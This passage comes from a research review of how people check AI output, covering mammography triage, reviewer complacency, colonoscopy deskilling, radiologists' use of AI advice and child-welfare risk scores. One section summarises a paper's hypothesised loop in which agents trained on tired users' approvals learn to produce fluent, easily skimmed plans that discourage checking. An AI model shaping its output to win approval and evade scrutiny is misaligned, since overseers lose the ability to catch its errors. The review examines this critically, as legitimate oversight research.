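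The display's design may also have helped the radiologists in the study by Gommers and colleagues. The AI's marks appeared only after a click, and the radiologists took about as long to reach the cancer with AI as without it. The researchers suggest that the radiologists began with their usual search and then turned to the marks. Designers can also enforce this order by delaying the marks.

Many screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined the effect of replacing the first reader with AI. Second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong AI reading as after a wrong human one. This seems to contradict the idea that people defer to software, but the AI had the same sensitivity as the human first readers and lower specificity, so more of its mistakes were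 false flags. Readers may be good at rejecting those and still be poor at finding what the AI missed.

### Why people miss rare things

Prevalence is the share of cases in a queue that contain what the reviewer is looking for. People miss a larger share of targets when prevalence is low, even with unlimited time to look. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

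Researchers usually explain this by two changes in how people search. One is that people stop sooner. After a long run of empty images, they give up earlier because looking longer has rarely turned anything up and a quick "nothing there" is nearly always right. Eye-tracking research that Kunar cites found that when targets were rare, people made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target at all.

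The other change is a stricter criterion for saying that a target is present. In an invented example, a certain kind of faint shadow is 20 times as common on images with cancer as on healthy ones. If half of all images show cancer, an image with that shadow has a 95% chance of showing cancer. The chance falls to 69% if 10% of images show cancer, and to 17% if only 1% do. A sensible person would therefore want stronger evidence before reporting cancer when it is rarer.

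This strictness is harmful in screening because missing a cancer is much worse than raising a false alarm. A doctor should follow up a shadow with a 17% chance of being cancer, even though dismissing it would usually be correct. Wolfe also describes experiments in which targets were very common. People's criterion became less strict, so they missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms.

Some of the misses in these experiments were accidental key presses. People who have pressed the "absent" key hundreds of times may press it again before they can stop themselves. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) argued that letting people correct themselves removes much of the problem. According to Kunar, later experiments allowed corrections and still found more misses at low prevalence, so hasty key presses cannot explain the whole effect. Other researchers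 have found the effect in airport screeners and in drivers watching for hazards, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as hard to mitigate.

### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

Radiologists might resist the effect, since they have years of practice and know how harmful a miss can be. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a large hospital's screening queue under invented names. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a test case before the system revealed it. Cancer prevalence in the queue rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%.

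The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases, half of which were women with cancer, in a single session of about three hours, and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic (20%) than in the later session (27%), although that difference could be due to chance.

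The two settings differed in consequences as well as prevalence. Calling a case abnormal in the clinic means bringing a woman back for more tests, but in the laboratory it affected no one. That difference alone could make radiologists more willing to report doubtful findings in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. This is a reasonable reply to the idea that they tried harder in the laboratory, but it does not rule out a difference in how willing they were to report doubtful findings.

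A better-controlled comparison would be hard to run, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require thousands of healthy mammograms. The clinical result matches the pattern in laboratory experiments where only prevalence changed, so prevalence probably explains a good part of the difference.

### What an unmarked image tells the reviewer

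AI introduces the low-prevalence effect into review, in which people miss a target more often when it is rare. Even a mediocre system marks images with cancer more often than healthy ones, so cancer is rarer among the images it leaves unmarked. A reviewer who learns this will be more likely to miss the cancers in those images.

Kunar's first experiment shows how this can happen. Students with no medical training learned to recognise four cancers, which the experimenter had pasted into healthy mammograms. They then judged 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer, while software appeared to mark suspicious areas. Of the cancer images, 60 were marked correctly, 20 were marked in the wrong place, and 20 had no mark. A quarter of the 900 healthy images also had a mark.

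By these numbers, 26% of the marked images contained cancer, compared with 3% of the unmarked ones and 10% of all the images.

The students missed the fewest cancers when the mark was correct, more when it was in the wrong place, and the most when there was no mark. They were better at distinguishing cancer from healthy tissue on unmarked images than on images with a misplaced mark. But they missed more cancers on the unmarked images because, without a mark to suggest that something might be there, they required more evidence before reporting a cancer.

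The participants were students rather than doctors, and not all of them worked carefully. Kunar excluded one who had answered most trials of one session in under a fifth of a second each, and discarded 14.3% of the other students' data as too fast or too slow. The ranking still fits other evidence. *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) used an artificial task modelled on mammography and found that marks made people more likely to miss unmarked targets, especially when targets were rare. This effect disappeared with an interactive system.

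### Sorting screens into two piles

AI triage explicitly splits cases by risk. In another invented example, a clinic has 10,000 screening mammograms, 50 of which show cancer. The AI puts 7,000 in a low-risk pile that contains five of the cancers. Prevalence is 0.07% in that pile, or one cancer in 1,400 screens, and 1.5% in the remaining 3,000, or one in 67.

Real software can sort this well. In a 2025 study by Iris Chen and colleagues in Los Angeles, an AI classified 58.2% of ordinary two-dimensional mammograms as low risk (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). The other 41.8% contained 94.0% of the cancers (Imaging Technology News, 2025). The low-risk group therefore held 6% of the cancers, and cancer was about a tenth as common there as in the full set.

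If the low-prevalence effect holds here, readers will stop searching sooner in the low-risk pile, demand more evidence before reporting a cancer, and miss a larger share of the cancers there. In the remaining pile, they should miss a smaller share and raise more false alarms. In the 2005 experiment, the miss rate rose by 14 percentage points when prevalence fell tenfold, from 10% to 1%. The table gives rough estimates based on the assumption that readers follow the same trend, with each further tenfold fall adding another 14 points.

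| | Unsorted | Low-risk pile | Remaining pile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screens | 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Cancers | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Prevalence | 0.5% | 0.07% | 1.5% |
| Predicted miss rate | 34% | 46% | 28% |
| **Cancers missed** | **17.1** | **2.3** | **12.4** |

On these assumptions, readers miss nearly half of the cancers in the low-risk pile, but sorting still reduces the total missed from about 17 to about 15, because most of the cancers are now in a pile where readers are more likely to find them. Even if readers missed all five cancers in the low-risk pile, the total would be about 17 again.

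The benefit depends on readers doing better in the remaining pile. If they still miss 34% of the cancers there, the total missed is about 18, and triage has made detection slightly worse. They might not improve, because 98.5% of the women in that pile are still healthy and a reader may barely notice the difference. In an editorial on the study by Gommers and colleagues, which Hall quotes, Wolfe points out that removing half the cases from a typical screening queue would raise prevalence only from 0.4% to 0.8%, and wonders whether readers would behave as if it had risen much more.

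Readers might search the two piles differently if they respond to the labels as well as to how often they find cancer. Someone who opens a folder marked "elevated risk" may expect far more than one cancer in 67 screens and recall more women. One extra false alarm per hundred healthy women would mean about 30 more recalls in that pile. A "low risk" label could have the opposite effect, making readers less thorough before they have seen any cases. If the clinic instead mixed the piles and hid the scores, readers would still see one cancer in 200 screens and would have no reason to search differently.

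For the low-risk pile, the prediction extends the trend well beyond the 1% at which the 2005 experiment stopped. The closest evidence comes from a baggage-screening game whose players found 27% of the illegal items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, compared with 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If the same pattern holds for the low-risk pile, the 46% in the table is too optimistic. But each frequency is for a single item out of the 78 that players had to look for. Illegal items as a whole appeared much more often, so players were not searching through thousands of harmless bags in a row.

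The cancers in a real low-risk pile would also probably be smaller than the rest and harder for a person to see. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the cancers that the AI missed in the study by Chen and colleagues were commonly smaller. The table is based on the assumption that all cancers are equally visible, so it may understate how many cancers readers would miss in that pile. But Taib's readers, working alone, found 71% of the cancers the AI missed, so many of these cancers are visible to someone who is looking for them.

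Researchers don't yet know whether low prevalence explains why AI tools have helped less in clinics than in tests. Wolfe treats this as a hypothesis to test in a project listed on Grantome. A direct test of the two piles would give readers the same mammograms under different labels and at different prevalences, including one well below 1%. At a prevalence of 0.07%, the test would need about 70,000 screens to include just 50 cancers, so researchers would probably have to run it inside a working screening programme. Programmes can also change how many people read each pile, as the Swedish MASAI trial did.

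## How workload, time and skill loss weaken checking

As an AI model improves, its mistakes become rare, as cancer already is among women being screened, and a reviewer whose job is to catch the mistakes finds fewer and fewer. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about inattentive employees missing the mistakes of models that are usually right.

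### What a careful check buys

A careful check takes time and concentration, and people tend to make that effort where they expect it to be worthwhile. In a hypothetical example, a caseworker reviews 200 claims a day, and a careful check takes two minutes and always reveals an error if there is one. Checking every claim takes 400 minutes a day however good the AI is, but the caseworker finds far fewer errors in that time if the AI is rarely wrong than if it is often wrong.

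| AI accuracy | Errors per day | Days with no errors | Checking time per error found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 10 | Almost none | 40 minutes |
| 99% | 2 | 13% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.2 (one every five days) | 82% | 33 hours 20 minutes |

If the AI is 95% accurate, it gets one claim in 20 wrong, which is probably often enough to keep the caseworker in the habit of checking. At 99.9%, the caseworker checks about a thousand claims to find one error. On most days skimming would give the same result as careful checking, so the caseworker learns that skimming works. Missing an error doesn't correct that impression, because a caseworker who skims past it doesn't know it was there.

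A more accurate model can leave fewer errors in the end even if people check it less. Over 220 working days, the 95% model makes 2,200 errors, and a caseworker who catches 70% of them lets 660 through. The 99.9% model makes only 44, so far fewer get through even if the caseworker catches none. But the office is then paying for checks that no longer catch errors. If employers changed the format of their payslips and the model began to misread them, the caseworker might not notice for weeks.

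The caseworker also has less at stake than the claimant, and making reviewers answerable for accuracy is one way to narrow that gap.

### When rejecting an output takes extra work

If reviewers weigh effort in this way, they should reject fewer outputs when rejecting takes longer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) tested this on 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and marked each figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants could reject a figure with a click, and the other half also had to type in the right one.

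Those who had to type accepted more of the incorrect figures, as expected, but they also rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject any figure, without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones.

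Reluctance to type may be only part of the explanation. Someone who has to supply the right figure must first look it up in the table, and may find that the AI was right. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, a far higher error rate than an office would tolerate. When an AI is right 95% of the time, reviewers have many more correct outputs to reject by mistake, so making rejection harder could even improve total accuracy. But it would also let more of the AI's errors through, which is a problem if the office employs reviewers to catch them. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another supply the corrections, so that rejecting an output takes the judge no extra work.

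Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey on AI and automation. The half with less favourable views caught more of the incorrect figures and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more of the correct ones.

Employers should be careful about hiring sceptics on this evidence. The task contained more wrong figures than right ones, which favoured people inclined to reject them. The same inclination could easily lower accuracy with an AI that is nearly always right. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics' results may be due to some other trait they share.

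Two other findings fit the effort account less well. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate tenth. They did no better than the rest, but the bonus was worth only about seven pence to the average participant, so this is a weak test of incentives. The researchers also made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and this had no effect on how people checked the other seven. If reviewers adjust their effort to the errors they see, three wrong figures in a row should have made them more careful. However, ten tables may be too few to form or break a habit, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been too short to show fatigue.

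Effort alone doesn't catch every error. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. A reviewer who doesn't know those rules can spend a long time on such a figure without noticing the error.

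### Better AI, less careful recruiters

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an earlier working paper, turned the effort account into a mathematical model. In a simplified version, a right decision is worth 1 to the reviewer and a wrong one 0. A careful check costs an amount C and always gives the right answer. Checking is therefore worth 1 − C, and accepting the AI output is worth the probability that it is right, which gives a simple rule:

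check if the probability that the AI is wrong is greater than C

Suppose C is 0.02. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer checks everything and every decision is right. When the error rate drops to 1%, the reviewer checks nothing and 1% of decisions are wrong, so the better AI leads to worse decisions. Accuracy then recovers as the AI improves further and the remaining errors disappear.

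The reviewer in this example is behaving sensibly. After subtracting the effort of checking, the first arrangement is worth 0.98 per case and the second 0.99. This behaviour becomes a problem when a mistake harms the organisation or the public more than it harms the reviewer.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 résumés and judged whether the applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested their skills, so each judgment could be marked right or wrong. Recruiters worked either without an AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% or almost always, and those with an AI knew how accurate it was. They earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The table gives approximate results for the last 32 résumés, which followed a practice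 round with feedback.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Sections opened (clicks) | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI spent much longer on each résumé than those with the 85%-accurate AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Dell'Acqua describes the second group as falling asleep at the wheel, but they spent about as long as recruiters who had no AI. Even recruiters with a near-perfect AI opened as many sections of each résumé as those working alone. The group with the weakest AI was the unusual one, perhaps because a doubtful recommendation takes time to weigh against one's own opinion. The extra time also shrank, from about 12 seconds per résumé in the first half of the task to about 8 in the second.

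There is much less evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (P = 0.52). On a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the 75% group did better, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this difference would replicate but is more optimistic about the result for time. Collins also points out that the instructions described the two systems in different words as well as with different percentages, so it is unclear which recruiters responded to.

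Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Their own decisions were right 74% of the time, so their overrides lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. In the model, a careful person is always right, but recruiters working alone were wrong on more than a quarter of the résumés. Staying alert is only worthwhile when the reviewer can see something the AI has missed.

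### Heavy caseloads and short deadlines

Even a caseworker who wants to check every claim carefully may not have time. If the 200 claims become 300, careful checks would take ten hours. In an eight-hour day, the caseworker could check 228 claims carefully and glance at the other 72 for 20 seconds each. The AI's scores may determine which claims get only a glance. Fact-checkers, for example, spend less time on items that an AI has scored with confidence.

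Experiments suggest that time limits have a modest effect. In the pathology experiment, a countdown slightly increased reliance on the AI but did not produce more reversals. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people anchored more on the AI's answer when they had less time to decide.

The time people choose to take is harder to interpret, because they slow down when they are careful, when they are confused and when the case is hard. In the emissions task, time taken had almost no correlation with accuracy. After adjustment for other factors, slower participants were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong figures, but rejected more right ones. Dell'Acqua's recruiters sped up in the second half of their task without becoming less accurate, perhaps because they had learned what to look for.

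Multitasking is central to the idea of complacency, but divided attention alone did not cause the misses in the 1999 flight simulator experiment. The unaided students had the same tasks and missed very little. Having several tasks may have given the aided students a reason to stop watching the gauges, but the experimenters did not test anyone with fewer tasks.

Sánchez cites research showing that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. These conditions probably weaken human review of AI output too, but none of these experiments varied the number of cases a reviewer had to finish in a shift, the factor a manager would most want to know about.

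### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Reviewers who rely on an AI for months might also lose some of the skill they need to check it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this loss in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), which studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with unaided ones from the three months after.

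In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years in practice.

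This observational study relied on existing records, and much else changed over the same winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who had been waiting may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the records lacked a reason for referral in more than a third of the unaided cases.

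The results from the days when the AI was on also raise doubts. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the autumn. Yet a review of 20 randomised trials found that such software raised detection by 8.1 percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials overstated the benefit, because doctors in the unaided groups had already come to depend on AI. A change in the patients would explain the result at least as simply, since it would lower detection both with and without the software.

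Chance may also have exaggerated the drop. It was largest at the two centres with the highest starting rates, as would be expected if they had just had an unusually good few months. But the rate fell at all four centres, which is harder to attribute to luck at one or two of them. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so any extra growths the doctors missed were probably not the most dangerous ones.

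In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Sánchez calls the finding a signal, the review's term for results that come from a single study or from a design that leaves other explanations open.

Even if AI was the cause, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with decades of practice seem unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. But they could get used to the software's help and search in a more relaxed way even when it was off. The researchers suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused. Such a habit might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill. Records of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel could have helped test this explanation, but the study had none.

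A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
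| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse without the AI than it had at the start. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The adjusted Polish estimate was a 31% fall, so the Norwegian results appear to rule out an effect that large in Norway, but not a smaller one.

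The two studies may also have measured different things, because the Norwegian count left out polyps under 5 mm and would miss a decline limited to those. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing measurable from the software, and people are unlikely to become dependent on a tool that doesn't help them. For the inexperienced doctors, two years of ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

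### Supervising AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or running code. It sometimes stops to ask its user for approval, so the user is also a reviewer.

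Users get so many approval requests that they stop reviewing them closely. Agents also produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users get less practice at the underlying work too, and someone who no longer writes code will find it harder to recognise a bad change. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system can do alone, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

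Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no new experiment, and the evidence for the steps in its argument is uneven. They cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is good evidence that people take shortcuts when they supervise agents, but it does not show that those developers used to supervise them better.

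The evidence cited for the decline includes users' own accounts of struggling to stay attentive and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But the essay writers were handing over a task rather than supervising one, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors a person catches. A direct test would count how many planted errors the same people catch before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare them with people who had kept doing the work themselves.

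Mitchell and colleagues also describe a "potential" feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, and tired users approve anything fluent, agents will learn to produce plans that are easy to skim, which would make users check even less. The idea is plausible because there is evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that the loop has occurred with any agent. They propose looking for it by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires.

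They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as the work proceeds, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. This explains why supervising agents is difficult, but people also get better at difficult jobs with practice, and no long-term study of agent supervision yet shows whether practice outweighs the difficulty.

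Proposed remedies include breaks, regular practice without AI, and moving people between assisted and unassisted work. The Polish doctors were already doing something like the last two, because the AI was off for nearly half of the colonoscopies studied after its introduction. If the doctors did lose skill, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. But the results may instead reflect a change in the patients, in which case they are not evidence that working with AI erodes skill.

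## Ignoring AI output that is right

Many reviewers reject AI output that is right. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study, for example, lost accuracy by overriding their AI. Making reviewers more suspicious of the AI to correct careless checking helps people like these only if the added suspicion falls mainly on outputs that are wrong.

### Radiologists with a better AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They independently varied whether the radiologist saw an AI's prediction and whether the radiologist saw the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The AI used only the X-ray to estimate a probability for each condition.

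Most of the radiologists assessed each patient once. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, and 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared every answer with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and statistically combining its prediction with the radiologist's own raised the AUC to 0.88, so the AI's predictions could have made the radiologists more accurate. When the radiologists could see its prediction, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. But on average their probabilities came no closer to the specialists' verdict, and the radiologists took about 4% longer.

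Clinical history did help, bringing radiologists 4.0% closer to the specialists. It contains facts that an X-ray does not show. For example, a cloudy patch in the lung is probably pus if the patient has a persistent cough. Without a cough, it is more likely to be blood, which makes cancer more likely. Some of the gain may come from how the researchers measured accuracy, though, because the specialists who set the standard had read the same history.

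The AI had no effect on average because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it gave a middling probability. It helped radiologists who had been unsure without it, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Unfamiliarity with the tool doesn't explain this well. The radiologists had studied 50 example cases with the AI's output beforehand, and only 16% considered it inaccurate. Paying some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

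### Two errors in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule is simplest with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. New evidence multiplies the odds by a factor, which is how many times more common that evidence is among people who have the condition than among people who don't. The researchers' model, written in odds, is:

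odds after seeing the AI = (own odds)^d × (AI's factor)^b

The exponent d is the weight a person gives to their own evidence, and b is the weight they give to the AI's. Both are 1 for an ideal reasoner. The radiologists had 0.88 for their own evidence and 0.26 for the AI's, so they gave the AI far too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

The radiologists also got the AI's factor itself wrong. They treated the AI's findings as independent of their own, but both look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already taken into account much of what the AI has found.

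An invented example shows what each error does. Of 1,000 people who have a chest X-ray, 100 have pneumonia. A radiologist can see a shadow on 180 of the images, and half of those people have pneumonia. The AI detects the same shadows but is better at telling which ones are pneumonia. It gives 90 of these people an 80% chance of pneumonia and the other 90 a 20% chance, and both figures are accurate. It gives everyone without a shadow a chance of about 1%.

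The radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 50%, which is odds of 1. The AI then gives 20%, which is odds of 0.25. That figure already takes the shadow into account, so the radiologist should adopt it. The correct factor to multiply the radiologist's odds by is therefore 0.25.

A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence compares its 20% with the 10% of all patients who have pneumonia, and so sees it as a reason for more concern. It raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and multiplying the radiologist's own odds by 2.25 gives a probability of 69%. This reasoning is mistaken because it counts the shadow twice and overlooks that 20% is low for a patient with a shadow.

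The table adds the effect of underweighting, using 0.25 for the AI's weight and 1 for the radiologist's own.

| Radiologist's estimate | AI says 20% | AI says 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before seeing the AI | 50% | 50% |
| Correct response | 20% | 80% |
| Underweights the AI | 41% | 59% |
| Treats the AI as independent | 69% | 97% |
| Makes both errors | 55% | 71% |

A radiologist who only underweights the AI still moves in the right direction, so the AI helps, though less than it could. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds generally for people who weigh their own evidence correctly. The harm comes from treating the AI's output as independent of their own evidence. In the example, the radiologist who makes both errors goes from 50% to 55% when the correct answer is 20%.

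Persuading this radiologist to trust the AI more would make that mistake worse by pushing the estimate from 55% towards 69%, but persuading them to trust it less would lose most of the benefit when the AI's figure is 80%.

The real data fit this account fairly well. A model with underweighting alone predicted that the AI would help at every level of its prediction. Only the model that also included the error of treating the AI as independent reproduced the harm from middling predictions. In 22.5% of readings, that error led radiologists to move further from the specialists' verdict when an ideal reasoner would have moved closer.

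However, the researchers did not register this part of the analysis in advance, and they assumed that the probabilities radiologists reported captured everything relevant they saw in the image. The weights are also averages. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would. According to research that Agarwal and colleagues cite, those with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more. Overconfidence may therefore be part of the problem, as it seems to be among fact-checkers.

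### The same accuracy under two names

In the X-ray experiment, the researchers had to estimate how much the AI's prediction should count. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, avoided this by inventing a tool and setting its accuracy themselves. They asked 372 primary care doctors in Denmark to estimate the chance that patients in written cases had a urinary tract infection. Each doctor then saw a positive or negative result and gave a new estimate. About half of the doctors believed the result came from a dipstick, the ordinary urine test, and the rest believed it came from an AI.

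The stated accuracy was the same for both. The test would be positive for 80% of people with an infection and negative for 60% of people without one. A positive result therefore doubles the odds of infection (80% ÷ 40%), and a negative one divides them by three (20% ÷ 60%). A doctor who starts at a 50% chance of infection should go up to 67% after a positive result or down to 25% after a negative one.

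Doctors changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, but by 7.6 points less after an AI result. The AI average includes many doctors who barely changed their estimates in most cases. Such doctors made up 34.1% of those with the AI, compared with 6.7% of those with the dipstick.

The doctors responded about as much as they should to a positive AI result, but too little to a negative one. With the dipstick, they took into account that a negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one. They were therefore more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after an equally informative negative dipstick.

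Some of this caution is defensible. The doctors had used dipsticks for years, while the AI was hypothetical and they had only the researchers' word for its accuracy. But caution cannot explain why doctors also double counted evidence, as Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists. In three further cases, doctors saw both an AI result and a dipstick result, and the researchers told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account. These doctors revised their judgments almost as much as those who believed the two results were independent.

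### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A reviewer is right to depart from the AI when they have evidence the AI lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied this at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that scored each report's risk from 1 to 20, based on the family's records. The highest-risk reports also got a "mandatory" label, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss them.

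A technical fault then made some of the scores wrong, because database queries returned false zeros for parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores in a dataset of 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and what they had done.

Among reports shown with a score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, but only about 30% of the others. They sent 66% of all reports labelled "mandatory" for investigation, but 57% of those labelled by mistake. Screeners did take the tool into account, since the investigation rate for reports that deserved the label by the recalculated scores rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards.

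According to the researchers, the screeners had three advantages. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned to read those records before there was a score. The screeners probably had other evidence about the family that often indicated the same level of risk as the correct score, since nothing suggests that they discovered the fault.

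It is unclear whether screeners hired later would do as well, because they would have learned the job while seeing the score. The study is also retrospective, so it cannot separate the effects of the three advantages.

The screeners corrected some errors much better than others. When a score was too high, they mostly treated the report like any other with that score, except in the top band, and even there they followed the mistaken "mandatory" label more than half the time. This may be because an unnecessary investigation is easier to justify afterwards than a missed case of abuse, though the study did not test this.

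Investigations give some indication of whether the screeners chose well. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest. A county would have lost something by letting the score decide or by training its screeners to disregard it.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also choose which outputs to follow for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc define selective adherence as following advice when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. In experiments in the Netherlands, they showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

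In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

In a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find selective adherence. The experiment took place soon after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities' use of an algorithm contributed to discrimination. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to that danger. This is plausible, but the civil servants may also differ from the earlier participants in other ways. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign of selective adherence by race. Investigations of high-risk reports rose for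 both Black and white children after the county introduced the model, slightly more for white children.

Selective adherence can lead the same person to overrely on AI for one group and underrely on it for another. For example, a caseworker might accept mistaken "query" labels on claims from immigrants and override correct ones on claims from everyone else. The office's overall agreement rate could still look normal.

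### The same mark from a colleague or an AI

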